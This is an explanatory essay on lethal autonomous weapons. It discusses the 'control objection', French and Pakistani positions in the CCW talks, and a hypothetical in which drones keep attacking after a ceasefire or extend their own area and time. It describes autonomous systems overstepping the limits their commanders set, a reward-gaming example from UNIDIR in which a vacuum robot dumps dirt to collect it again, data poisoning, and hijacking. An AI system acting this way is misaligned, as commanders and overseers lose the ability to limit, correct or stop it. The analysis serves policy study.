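# Should states develop weapons that their military commanders cannot control?

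## The argument and the terms it depends on

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. Diplomats call selecting a target and applying force to it the weapon's "critical functions", which separates them from tasks such as navigation that worry few governments. People disagree about which weapons count as LAWS. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a range of views. Some people, at one end, count a landmine as autonomous because nobody controls when it goes off. Others, at the opposite end, define autonomous weapons as machines so independent that it is hard to believe any responsible state would want one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t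 Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

One argument against the most independent weapons, which we will call the control objection, is based on what armies want rather than on law or ethics. Soldiers work within a chain of command, the line of authority along which orders pass down and responsibility passes up. A weapon that may act outside its orders breaks this chain, so a commander who needs those orders carried out has no reason to deploy it.

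Governments have argued about such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts arms which cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It had 128 states parties in November 2026, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block what all the others support. Since 2017, most of the work has been done by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that the parties set up to study autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the parties gave the group two more years, without settling whether the result will be binding, A News reported. Much of the discussion in Geneva concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of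 armed conflict. IHL obliges those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions.

### The control objection, step by step

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A weapon serves a commander only if it does what the command intends and the command can limit or stop it.
2. Nobody can guarantee that a fully autonomous weapon will meet those conditions.
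3. Therefore a rational military will not field a fully autonomous weapon.

Commanders plan around when and where each weapon will fire. Troops advance when the shelling stops, and aircraft stay out of the airspace that air defences cover. A weapon that may fire at another time or place spoils the plan, even if it destroys many enemy forces. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay by a participant in the early Geneva meetings, argues that states will leave alone any weapon that proves too unpredictable, whatever the law, because such weapons "would serve no military purpose". The essay attributes much the same belief to France and the United Kingdom. Major Kathleen McKendrick of the British Army, writing in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018), found the legal case against unpredictable weapons compelling and the tactical case "even more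 so".

The argument has a gap. The first premise is that a military wants a weapon that obeys, and the second is only that nobody can guarantee obedience. A weapon without a guarantee might still obey nearly every time, so the conclusion follows only if a rational military refuses whatever risk is left. The people who make the argument do not always go that far. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* ultimately predicts that states will use autonomous weapons to the extent that they can foresee the behaviour with "a sufficient degree of certainty". The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on how American forces develop and use such weapons, similarly requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. If obedience need only be sufficiently certain, rather than guaranteed, the argument shows only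 that armies will not field weapons that are too unpredictable for the task. Hardly anyone would deny that, and each army judges for itself what is too unpredictable.

The argument also depends heavily on how "fully autonomous" is defined. If it means, as it does for France, a weapon with no link to the chain of command, the second premise is close to true by definition, but the conclusion then covers very few weapons, perhaps none that anyone plans to build. McKendrick defended a similarly demanding British definition, under which an autonomous system can understand "higher intent and orders", and she granted that almost certainly no such system exists.

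Not every military accepts the conclusion. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, which states that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Because the doctrine refers to a possible future need and does not define "completely autonomous", it is weak evidence that the United States would give up control, but better evidence that American planners no longer treat the idea as absurd. The 2023 directive may also change. A Spanish version of the report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, mentions a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90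 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

### Two policies from one conclusion

If the conclusion is right and no rational army will field these weapons, one response is that a ban is unnecessary, since self-interest will keep armies from fielding them anyway. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* tends toward this view and recommends a non-binding code of conduct. McKendrick likewise opposed a prohibition, partly because she thought IHL already rules out any system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

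The other response is that a ban should be easy to agree, because states would be giving up something they do not want. Some evidence supports this view. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, recorded that virtually every state that spoke at the CCW meeting of April 2018 stressed the need to keep human control over weapons. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the same meeting that a requirement of meaningful human control and a prohibition on weapons without it are "two sides of the same coin". Pakistan, whose worry about unpredictability resembles France's, asks for a binding treaty.

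Both responses accept the control objection, so it cannot settle which of them is right. They disagree about how long its conclusion will hold. Someone who thinks a ban unnecessary relies on armies to keep judging their interests in the same way, even under pressure and in wartime. Human Rights Watch (2017) welcomed many states' pledges not to acquire such weapons, but warned that "policy can expire, be overridden, and replaced". That is a reason to want a ban even if no army wants the weapon today. Under a consensus rule, however, a single government with doubts about the definition can make a ban hard to negotiate.

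### How it differs from the other objections

Most of the public case against autonomous weapons rests on other objections, which Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) sets out at length. The legal objection is that a machine could not weigh civilian harm against military advantage as a reasonable commander would, and could not reliably tell a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier, because that requires reading intentions from tone of voice or body language. The accountability objection is that nobody would be held responsible for an unlawful attack, because the commander did not order it, the programmer did not foresee it, and punishing a machine is pointless. The moral objection is that no machine should decide to kill a person, however well it performs.

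The control objection can start from the same fact as these other objections but draw a different conclusion. Human Rights Watch notes that a commander may know of a coming unlawful act and still be unable to prevent it, because communications have failed or the weapon acts too fast. Human Rights Watch objects that the commander may then escape blame, but a general who cares nothing about blame could still object that the weapon is doing something the general did not want. The Holy See comes closest to joining the moral and military worries. Its 2015 paper, quoted by Human Rights Watch, says it is "fundamentally immoral" to use a weapon whose behaviour we cannot completely control. A staff officer could share the worry about control without judging the weapon's use immoral.

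Two hypothetical weapons show how the control objection differs from the other three. The first applies IHL better than any soldier, but no commander can call it off. It might well pass the legal test that the law professor Marco Sassòli proposed in Geneva in 2014, which requires a machine to recognise the wounded as a human would and not "like God would do". The control objection would still apply. The second weapon obeys perfectly and belongs to a ruler who orders a massacre. The other three objections apply strongly to this weapon, but the control objection does not.

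The argument should hold even for a state that is indifferent to law. Human Rights Watch warns that autonomous weapons would suit an abusive leader, because troops sometimes refuse to fire on their own people and machines would not. That is true, but such a leader wants obedience more than most leaders do, and a weapon that nobody can stop would also endanger the leader.

In a 2013 survey of Americans that Human Rights Watch cites, 73 percent of active-duty military personnel opposed fully autonomous weapons. Their opposition could come from the control objection, but a moral objection would explain it equally well.

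### Four ways to lose control

McKendrick complained that discussions of losing control group different problems together. Her examples were a machine gun wired to a heat sensor, an operator with too much information and too little time, and a drone crew that feels detached from its own decisions. The last two are largely human failures. The weapon itself can cause a loss of control in four ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

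The simplest way to lose control of a weapon is to have no working communication link. The enemy may jam the link by drowning its radio signal in noise, or the designers may have left it out. The commander can then neither see what the weapon is doing nor send it a new order. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* points out that a power of recall needs a permanent connection, yet autonomy is attractive partly because the weapon carries on when the connection fails. Armies therefore have most use for autonomy where they are least able to take an order back. Any limits the command set before launch still apply without the link.

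A weapon can also behave in ways that nobody predicted, even when the communications link works. UNIDIR explained in 2017 that even the researchers who run a trained neural network do not fully understand the logic it has learned, and that nobody could then formally prove how a machine-learning system would behave. Tests cover only a sample of possible situations. A system may also follow its designers' stated goal in a way they did not intend. UNIDIR's example is a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for picking up dirt, that repeatedly dumps the same dirt out and picks it up again. Swarms are harder still to predict, because machines acting together can behave in ways that none of them does alone. But a commander can have control in the sense that matters here without knowing which target the weapon will hit or exactly when. If the drones attack only tanks, and only in one valley, the commander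 can foresee the kind of result, though not which tank will be hit.

A system can also change its own mission by taking on a new purpose, area, duration or class of target without human approval. Learning in the field does not by itself change the mission, since a drone might get better at telling a truck from a tank and still keep strictly to its orders. But learning does make a change of mission harder to rule out. Engineers can freeze some systems before use, while others keep updating themselves from sensor data, and UNIDIR observes that a weapon that keeps updating soon differs from the one that passed the tests.

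Finally, an enemy may capture or hack the weapon, so that someone other than the commander controls it. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive called this "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version lists cyber-attacks, tampering in the industrial supply chain, and spoofing (feeding the weapon false signals) among the causes of failure. A permanent communications link is the obvious way to keep the weapon recallable, but it gives hackers another way in.

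### The drones and the ceasefire

A hypothetical case shows how much these differences matter. A commander sends armed drones to search a 10 km by 10 km area for two hours and attack any enemy armoured vehicles they find. Soon after launch, the enemy jams the communications link. Forty minutes in, the two governments declare a ceasefire. The commander wants to recall the drones but has no way to send the order.

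In version A the drones cannot leave the box or operate beyond the two hours. The commander no longer controls whether they attack. For another 80 minutes they may hit a vehicle anywhere in 100 square kilometres, and one hit could wreck the ceasefire. But if the software works as designed, the limits on place, time and type of target still hold, so the possible harm has a known limit. The commander can also keep friendly troops out of the box and use another channel to warn the other side to keep its vehicles out until minute 120.

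In version B the drones may extend both the area and the time. If a column of tanks drives out of the box at minute 115, the drones can follow it. The commander chose the starting point and the first task but controls nothing after that. The attack will end eventually, when the drones run out of fuel or ammunition, but no order sets where or when. A warning to the other side would have to cover everywhere the drones could fly.

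The Department of Defense would reject version B. Its directive calls for weapons that complete an attack within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that otherwise break off or contact an operator. With the link down, the drones cannot contact an operator, so they would have to break off. Version A comes much closer to meeting the rule, but the commander's intentions changed at minute 40 and the drones cannot receive the new orders. A designer could make them break off whenever the link drops, but the enemy could then stop the whole attack with a jammer.

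Commanders can still lose control of either version in the other ways. The drones in version A may mistake a bus inside the box for an armoured vehicle. The box is a set of coordinates in software, and a hacker who changes them can send the drones anywhere within range.

Both versions count as autonomous weapons under the American definition, which requires only that a weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The control objection plainly applies to version B. Whether it applies to version A depends on the word "or" in the first premise, which requires that the command can limit or stop the weapon. From minute 40, version A is limited, but its commander cannot stop it, and people who agree that armies need control can disagree about whether that is enough.

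## France: a fully autonomous weapon has no military use

France raised autonomous weapons at the CCW in 2013 and chaired the first meeting of experts on them the following year. At the third meeting, in April 2016, French diplomats officially objected to full autonomy on the grounds of control. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* quotes their statement that total autonomy, which removes the link with a human operator, goes against the command's need for "situation awareness and operational control". A commander can have neither if the weapon doesn't report back or take orders.

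France defined a fully autonomous weapon as one with "absolutely no link (communication or control) with the military chain of command". *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017), a survey of European policies for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes the French working paper that contains this definition. The weapon could move, adapt to its surroundings, pick a target and fire without anyone's approval. France expected it to learn by itself, because battlefields vary and engineers find it hard to write value judgements into an algorithm. It could then choose targets by criteria that nobody had programmed. France excluded remotely operated weapons, supervised weapons and existing automatic weapons from the definition.

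The word "useless" comes from Jeangène Vilmer, who wrote *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*. He belonged to the French delegation in 2014, 2015 and 2016 but wrote the essay in his own name. The French version, *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2016), argues that a fully autonomous weapon would be unpredictable, that a machine is useful only if people can predict what it will do, and that the weapon would therefore have no military use. He puts the last two steps in quotation marks without naming a speaker, so they may be France's own words or another delegation's. Only the French version says outright that the need for predictability excludes fully autonomous weapons.

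The weapon France defined in 2016 had no link to its commander and was also unpredictable. A weapon may have only one of these faults. A torpedo, for example, might send its commander no information after launch and still do exactly what its makers expect. Anyone who calls such a weapon useless has to show that one fault is enough to make it so.

Jeangène Vilmer reported that Britain shared the belief that LAWS might never exist, and for the same reason, their lack of military use. The British statements that Kayser and Denk quote suggest another reason. Britain did say that LAWS "do not, and may never, exist", but its 2011 doctrine described autonomous systems as in effect self-aware, with a human level of understanding, and its 2017 doctrine set much the same demanding standard that McKendrick defended. Under the 2017 doctrine, an autonomous aircraft's overall activity would be predictable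 even if its individual actions were not. Commanders would have plenty of use for such a machine, but Britain doubted whether anyone could build it. That doubt weakens as machines improve, whereas the French argument applies to any weapon outside human command, however capable it becomes. The two governments were talking about different weapons, so their agreement adds little support to the French argument.

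### From "premature" to "must be prohibited"

In 2016 France argued that a preventive ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) would "appear premature" because nobody could call them "intrinsically contrary" to international humanitarian law, according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*. It said machines might one day respect the law better than soldiers do in some circumstances, and that a commander would still judge, before launch, how likely civilians were to be nearby and what the attack would gain. France promised to develop or use LAWS only if they proved fully compliant with international law.

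This fits poorly with the military argument, because a government that thinks a weapon useless has little reason to preserve the option of using it lawfully. Concern about other weapons probably explains part of France's position. Jeangène Vilmer warned that a loose definition could cover weapons that armies already had. He also recorded that France's main priorities at the April meeting were a formal group of experts and no mention of a possible preventive ban, both of which it got.

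The date when France renounced fully autonomous weapons depends on what counts as renouncing them. *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021) dates the decision to 2013, but in 2016 the government set conditions for developing them, so it had probably not renounced them outright. In 2018 President Emmanuel Macron said he was "categorically opposed" to LAWS because they would abolish accountability. The firmest date is 5 April 2019, when the defence minister, Florence Parly, promised in a speech at Saclay, near Paris, that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day". The Defense Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), requested by Parly's ministry, cites that speech as the government's renunciation.

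On 27 September 2021 France asked other states to make the same promise. Its working paper for the GGE, *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), proposed that the parties to the CCW commit not to "develop, acquire or use" fully autonomous weapons. Each government would regulate partially autonomous weapons through its own policies. The paper left open whether the commitment would be legally binding. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) submitted a joint paper the following year. France later listed it among its guidance on the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

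France used stronger language in 2024. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, France (2024) wrote that weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command "must be prohibited", and supported a new protocol to the CCW. In a working paper that November, France (2024) urged states to "renounce and prohibit" weapons that act without any human subordination, but said that other autonomous weapons "do not call for a ban". In *Position de la France concernant les systèmes d'armes autonomes*, the deputy Arnaud Le Gall (2024) asked the government for its exact position. The foreign ministry replied on 10 December that France wanted the protocol to be legally binding.

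The draft that France wrote with six other European states and attached to its submission would prohibit fully autonomous weapons. It would also prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can limit, anticipate and control as IHL requires in the circumstances of their use. That could include a drone that stayed within the chain of command but behaved too erratically.

### What changed French policy

In its 2021 paper, France did not explain the reversal, but it gave different reasons from those of 2016. It said that fully autonomous weapons could offer no "sustainable assurance" that they would comply with IHL, and that they would conflict with principles on human responsibility, human-machine interaction and accountability that the CCW parties had agreed on in 2019. It did not argue that the weapons lack military use.

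France's legal position changed less than the move from "premature" to "prohibited" suggests. France had denied that such weapons were unlawful in themselves, and it could still deny this while doubting that anyone could show them to be lawful. The burden of proof had shifted. In 2016 France would not support a ban on weapons that might turn out to be lawful, but by 2021 it saw the lack of any assurance that they would be lawful as enough reason to prohibit them.

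Macron and Parly had committed the government at home before it proposed anything of the kind in Geneva, so political leadership explains part of the change. In its paper, France then credited the Defense Ethics Committee's opinion and took much of its definition of partially autonomous weapons from it almost word for word. But the Committee had mainly recommended that France itself refuse to use, manufacture or export fully autonomous weapons. In June 2021 Jeangène Vilmer, by then a member of the Committee, still described a preventive ban as the question states disagreed on.

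The most likely explanation of the last step is that the new category let France support a ban on LAWS without putting partially autonomous weapons at risk. The Committee insisted that any refusal of LAWS, "whether under French or international law", should not extend to partially autonomous weapons under human command, and those weapons now had a definition of their own. This is an inference from the order of events and the wording of the two documents. It would also explain why France could change its policy on a ban while its view of the weapons stayed the same.

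### Two definitions

The Defense Ethics Committee has 18 members, including a former chief of the defence staff, a former army chief of staff, lawyers, engineers and academics. The minister asked for its opinion in January 2020, and it answered on 29 April 2021.

The Committee defines a fully autonomous weapon, which it calls simply a LAWS, as one whose programming allows it to change its own rules of operation, especially those for engaging targets, beyond the framework of use that people have set. Under this definition, the weapon can also compute decisions and act on them without a human commander assessing the situation.

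A partially autonomous weapon, or PALWS, is one to which the command can assign tasks such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets. The command first assesses the situation and takes responsibility, then assigns the tasks under certain conditions and within limits of time and space. The weapon must also have safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and report on it.

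In 2016 France had asked whether the weapon had a link to the chain of command, but the Committee's definition depends on whether the weapon can rewrite its own limits. The opinion also reproduces definitions from the French joint doctrine centre, which writes concepts and doctrine for all three military services. The centre describes a fully autonomous system as one that is not subordinate to the chain of command and that nobody can therefore control or deactivate.

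The example of the drones and the ceasefire from the previous section illustrates the change. According to the doctrine centre, a semi-autonomous system that unexpectedly loses its link must keep strictly to the last mission framework it received. That framework may require it to return, or to finish the mission and wait until the link comes back. Version A meets this standard even though the commander cannot recall the drones. Version B fails it because its drones can extend their own limits, which makes them fully autonomous with or without jamming. The centre therefore accepts limits on a weapon as sufficient control when the commander temporarily cannot stop it.

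The Committee also observed that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would call "autonomous" some weapons that the doctrine centre calls "semi-autonomous", and that this difference matters for classifying weapons already in service.

The Committee mentions some experts who think that a machine able to modify its own programming is a contradiction in terms, since a human must have programmed that ability. The Committee similarly wrote that autonomy depends on software and that people set the software's rules, including any rule that lets the system disregard the others. On this view, a weapon can be fully autonomous only if a designer permits it. A partially autonomous weapon that a hacker hijacks, or that mistakes its target, is out of control in an ordinary sense but is not a LAWS. The French refusal does not cover these cases, for which France relies on testing and safeguards.

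### The reasons for refusal

The Defense Ethics Committee's first reason for refusing fully autonomous weapons is that they would break the chain of command. Its second is a constitutional principle, the "liberty of action to dispose of the armed forces". The Committee derives this principle from Articles 5, 15, 20 and 21 of the French Constitution, which put the armed forces at the disposal of the President and the government, and it cites two constitutional rulings of 2014 and 2015. Military leaders answer for the use of force under the authority of those elected leaders, so a weapon that sets its own mission would take part of the decision away from both groups.

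A general willing to risk losing control of a weapon could dismiss the objection that commanders need control. The constitutional principle would still apply, because a general has no power to give away the government's authority over the armed forces. But the principle belongs to French law, so it gives other states no reason to refuse the weapon unless their own constitutions contain something similar.

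The Committee's other reasons have less to do with control. It thought that there could be no assurance that fully autonomous weapons would comply with IHL, and that they carried a risk of proliferation. It also thought they would contradict the honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity that French soldiers commit themselves to, and might cause an "identity crisis" in the armed forces. The public might also stop supporting operations that relied on them. The Committee called the government's decision sound on ethical, legal and operational grounds, but it did not call the weapons useless. Only the operational ground resembles the argument of 2016.

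### Safeguards for partially autonomous weapons

The voluntary code that Jeangène Vilmer proposed in 2016 would have let armies use LAWS only against targets that are military by nature, away from towns, and within limits of time and space. It also required that the operator be able to switch off the autonomous mode and that the weapon not fire in cases of doubt. By 2021, France had made limits of time and space part of its definition of the weapons it would permit.

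The Defense Ethics Committee wanted the command to set a framework for each mission, covering the target, the limits of space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. The weapon should never be able to leave this framework unless the chain of command intervenes. Only the chain of command should be allowed to change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel the mission. If an emergency seems to call for a new framework, someone in the chain of command should have to approve it explicitly. One weapon should not be allowed to assign another a mission outside the original framework without the same approval, a rule that matters most for swarms.

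When the enemy jams the link, a weapon cannot get its commander's approval for a new framework, so these rules lead to the same result as the doctrine centre's. France accepts that a drone may then carry out an outdated order, but does not accept that it may give itself a new one.

The rules on stopping a weapon are more flexible. The Committee recommended emergency deactivation systems "if necessary" and listed ways for people to take back control, including constant communication, tracking the weapon's position, a device that aborts an attack in progress, and orders confirmed by two separate means. The weapon could also destroy itself when it loses contact, depending on its speed and surroundings. The Committee considered a device for disabling the weapon very important but "merely one solution", so a French weapon could qualify as partially autonomous without one.

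The Committee was least strict about learning. It advised engineers to use machine learning only off-line, so that they control the data and the changes to the system. But it accepted that a partially autonomous weapon may carry software that can change the weapon's own rules, or another weapon's, during a mission. It asked that the conditions for such learning be clearly specified. A weapon that changes its own rules meets half of the Committee's description of a LAWS. It is permitted only because its changes must stay within the framework, so the distinction is only as reliable as the software that enforces this limit.

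The Committee also did not require a human to approve each shot. It asked whether a machine may legitimately take over targeting and opening fire, and recommended a risk analysis with "no a priori exclusion" of scientific and technological advances. Macron had said in 2018 that a human being must give the green light, and France's 2024 submission wanted humans to make "critical decisions over the use of force". These positions are consistent only if the green light can be a decision to launch the weapon within limits. If it means a decision to fire at a particular target, a partially autonomous weapon that engages targets by itself violates Macron's requirement.

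### What the Committee concedes

Several passages of the opinion undercut the claim that a fully autonomous weapon has no military use. In paragraph 55, the Defense Ethics Committee explains that a LAWS could go beyond the time and space set for its mission, but admits that it cannot rule out "exceptional cases" in which overriding the specifications would create an operational advantage and be acceptable to the command. Version B of the ceasefire drones could be such a case in an ordinary battle, where a commander might be delighted that they had followed the tanks out of the box and destroyed them.

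Paragraph 55 refutes the claim if "no military use" means that the weapon could never help. The claim still holds if it means that the weapon is not worth having on balance, because a commander cannot plan around a lucky deviation, and the same freedom might lead the drones to attack a friendly column the next day. The Committee gives no example of its exceptional cases or estimate of how often they would arise.

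The Committee wrote that because commanders might sometimes accept a weapon that exceeds its limits, the line between fully and partially autonomous weapons must rest on technical or organisational safeguards, not just on proper use by humans. This weakens the claim that fully autonomous weapons have no military use, since an army with no reason to want them would have little need for safeguards against its own commanders. The Committee also worried that leaders may be tempted to use partially autonomous weapons without good reason because no soldiers' lives are at risk.

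In paragraph 58, the Committee saw no reason to think that terrorist groups, or certain states "which do not share our values", would refrain from seeking and using fully autonomous weapons. They might do so regardless of the effects on civilians or even, in some circumstances, on their own troops. In P4, one of the opinion's guiding principles, the Committee called the use of such weapons by an enemy "likely".

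A terrorist group that wants to spread panic may not need a weapon that follows a plan, so its interest in a LAWS does not count heavily against the French argument. Interest from a state willing to risk its own troops does count heavily, because that state would be accepting the harm that is supposed to make the weapon pointless. The Committee attributes the difference between France and such a state to values, so its argument becomes a claim about what France will tolerate rather than what any army needs. That is a weaker basis for predicting that nobody will field the weapon, though it may be a stronger basis for French policy. The Committee offers little evidence that enemy use is likely. It cites a French government forecast that robots, some of them "entirely autonomous", would be standard on battlefields by 2030, which also mentions American and Chinese ambitions.

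P4 also calls for France to continue research into military artificial intelligence and weapons automation, partly to counter enemy LAWS. This weakens the argument less, because a weapon that is useless to its owner's plans can still kill enemy soldiers. An army may reasonably decline to build such a weapon and still want a defence against it. States that have given up chemical weapons, for example, still study how to protect their troops from them.

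Engineers testing a defence against a weapon that rewrites its own mission need something that behaves like that weapon. The Committee asked for a strict ethical framework and controls to prevent a gradual shift towards weapons that "could ultimately escape human control". The commitment that France proposed later that year covers developing, acquiring and using fully autonomous weapons, but it does not define where research ends and development begins.

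### Which weapons France can still field

France held in 2016 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist, and the Committee repeated this in 2021, so French forces gave up no existing weapons by renouncing them. The category France still permits is large. Jeangène Vilmer suggested that it could include the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, loitering munitions that circle over an area until they find a target. He added the American Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs and the Sea Hunter, an American drone warship. The Dutch government, by contrast, called the Harpy, another loitering munition, an autonomous weapon without qualification, according to Kayser and Denk. France could build or buy weapons of all these types without breaking its promise, if they stayed within a framework set by the command. Critics have asked whether France is renouncing only weapons that nobody wanted.

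The Defense Ethics Committee clearly expected French forces to want partially autonomous weapons. Missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound leave defenders little time to react, and a swarm of small armed drones can overwhelm a base defended by hand. The committee thought that French troops might one day steer armed swarms themselves, and that by 2030 the army might have robots to help soldiers clear routes. It also wanted France to keep pace with its allies so that their forces could fight together. In its December 2024 answer to Le Gall, the foreign ministry said the national strategy was to develop military artificial intelligence ambitiously and responsibly. The strategy has three principles: respect for international law, the responsibility of human command, and appropriate human control over weapons.

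Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a new French drone complies with those principles. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* points out that a piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous one would look the same but have different software. The Committee drew up questions for the lawyers who review new weapons, such as whether the drone goes on learning during a mission, until what stage the command can cancel an attack, and what the drone does when it loses contact. The answers would show whether a drone complies, but governments tend to treat the results of such reviews as confidential, and the ICRC has accepted this.

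French procedure requires a new legal review when an innovation changes what a weapon does so much that the earlier opinion may no longer hold, but the ministry has to recognise the change. A drone could enter service as partially autonomous and become fully autonomous years later through a software update, and nobody outside the ministry would see any difference.

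## Pakistan: weapons outside human control should be banned by treaty

Pakistan called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons on 30 May 2013, eight years before France first asked other states to renounce them. Governments were debating the subject together for the first time, at the UN Human Rights Council. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had recommended that each state suspend its own work on such weapons. The Pakistani delegate, Mariam Aftab, answered that national moratoria did not go far enough and that states should consider a ban. *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (Wareham, 2013) prints her speech as delivered. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016), by Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, describes Pakistan as the first country to call for a ban.

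### The case Pakistan made from 2013 to 2017

Aftab called a war in which one side risks only money "one-sided killing". She argued that cheaper wars would be more frequent, and that developing countries would suffer most because they had borne the brunt of war since the end of the Cold War. She also thought states had to act early, because experience with drones showed that such a technology is almost impossible to restrict once armies have it. UN Geneva (2013), the official summary of the debate, gave this last point as Pakistan's reason for a ban.

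At the first CCW meeting on the subject, in May 2014, Pakistan ranked LAWS with gunpowder and nuclear weapons as revolutions in warfare. According to the summaries in *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), it argued that machines lack morality and intuition, that nobody could program them to comply with IHL, and that nobody would answer for what they did. In October 2014, Ambassador Zamir Akram told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that LAWS would be "illegal, unethical, inhumane and unaccountable", according to Aaj News' *Pakistan calls for ban on autonomous weapons* (2014). Pakistan repeated the four adjectives to the committee in 2016 and used them again in 2017.

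The control objection does not appear in any of these speeches or summaries, but other governments raised it at the same meetings. The French chair of the 2014 meeting reported that some states did not expect the weapons to become reality, because armies need to keep human control over operations. Wareham does not record which states. In 2016, Japan asked whether there was "any necessity" to develop systems that might be outside their operators' command and control.

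The record is incomplete. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2016 CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons* (2016) lists five interventions by the Pakistani delegation that April, and Wareham gives the content of only three. Pakistan may have argued, in a remark that nobody summarised, that armies would find the weapons useless. But this was not part of the case that Pakistan made in New York year after year. It came closest in an October 2023 speech, when it asked how far humans would keep control of military AI and hold the "off switch". Even there, Pakistan was worried about nuclear risk and arms races and did not claim that the weapons would be useless to armies.

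Pakistan's argument is therefore related to the control objection but differs on who is harmed. The control objection is that a weapon its commanders cannot control harms the army that owns it, while Pakistan expects the owner to benefit and other countries to be harmed. If armies had no use for these weapons, nobody would fight more wars because of them, and Aftab's main worry would disappear. Anyone who shares that worry cannot count on armies to avoid the weapons out of self-interest, and so has a reason, beyond the control objection, to want a treaty.

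### A definition by function

Pakistan defines autonomous weapons by what they can do. According to Wareham's record of the April 2016 CCW meeting, Pakistan said that autonomy is the "ability to select targets" and that lethality covers force used in attack or defence, against people or other objects. Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), a working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, calls LAWS a "capability category" that includes any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions.

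This definition covers much more than the French one, which requires a weapon to escape the chain of command or rewrite its own limits. For Pakistan, both versions of the ceasefire drones are LAWS because both choose which tanks to attack, even though version A never leaves its box. Version A exactly fits Akram's description of LAWS in a 2014 speech as weapons that fire on "pre-programmed targets on their own" (quoted in The Express Tribune, *Following the Charter*, 2014).

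Pakistan first demanded a ban on all weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. This would have covered some missile defences already in service, including systems that no government considers out of control. By 2023 Pakistan had kept this wide definition but proposed to prohibit only some of the weapons it covered and regulate the others. France, which had started without proposing a ban, arrived at the same two-tier structure.

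### From unpredictable behaviour to unlawful weapons

Control becomes central to Pakistan's case in the 2023 working paper. Pakistan argues there that autonomy in selecting and engaging targets brings "layers of unpredictability". It says machine learning adds to the unpredictability, because the software inherits the biases of its training data, and that speed adds still more.

The point about learning is the better supported of the two. Engineers train a target-recognition system on examples, and they can only partly predict how it will behave on anything unlike them. If the training pictures show tanks on the plains of Punjab, engineers learn little from a test there about how the system will classify a snow-covered lorry in Kashmir. In its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI, Pakistan warned of this gap between test conditions and the battlefield. It also warned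 of "data poisoning", in which an enemy corrupts the data a system learns from or relies on, and of the difficulty of finding out why a "black box" reached its decision.

Pakistan does not explain its point about speed. A fast machine can be as predictable as a slow one. A car's airbag, for example, fires in a fraction of a second and does the same thing every time. But speed matters when people are supposed to catch a machine's mistakes, because the machine may make a second mistake before anyone notices the first. It also matters when opposing armies' fast systems react to each other, because neither army can test its system against the other's software.

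Pakistan also argues in the working paper that IHL was written for humans and depends on human judgement, which no machine can replace "regardless of [its] sophistication". It concludes that a weapon whose critical functions lie outside human control breaches IHL. This argument is separate from the earlier one about unpredictability, because it applies even to a perfectly predictable weapon. Better engineering could therefore weaken the argument about unpredictability without affecting this one.

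Pakistan's argument about judgement is incomplete because it does not define human control. The commander of version A decided to attack tanks, in one valley, for two hours. Someone who counts that as human control over the decision to use force can accept Pakistan's whole legal argument and still deploy the drones, while someone who requires a human decision for each tank cannot. In 2016 Pakistan had reservations about the phrase "meaningful human control", which it thought offered an approach but did not answer the technological, legal and moral requirements. Pakistan had not resolved that objection when its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, used the phrase in September 2025. He asked the Security Council to prohibit military AI without meaningful human control, according to Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI* (2025).

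### The proposed treaty

Pakistan wants a new protocol to the CCW, and its model is Protocol IV, which banned blinding lasers in 1995 before armies had put them to use. Pakistan's draft would prohibit states from developing, deploying or using an autonomous weapon that:

- can use force although no human controls that decision;
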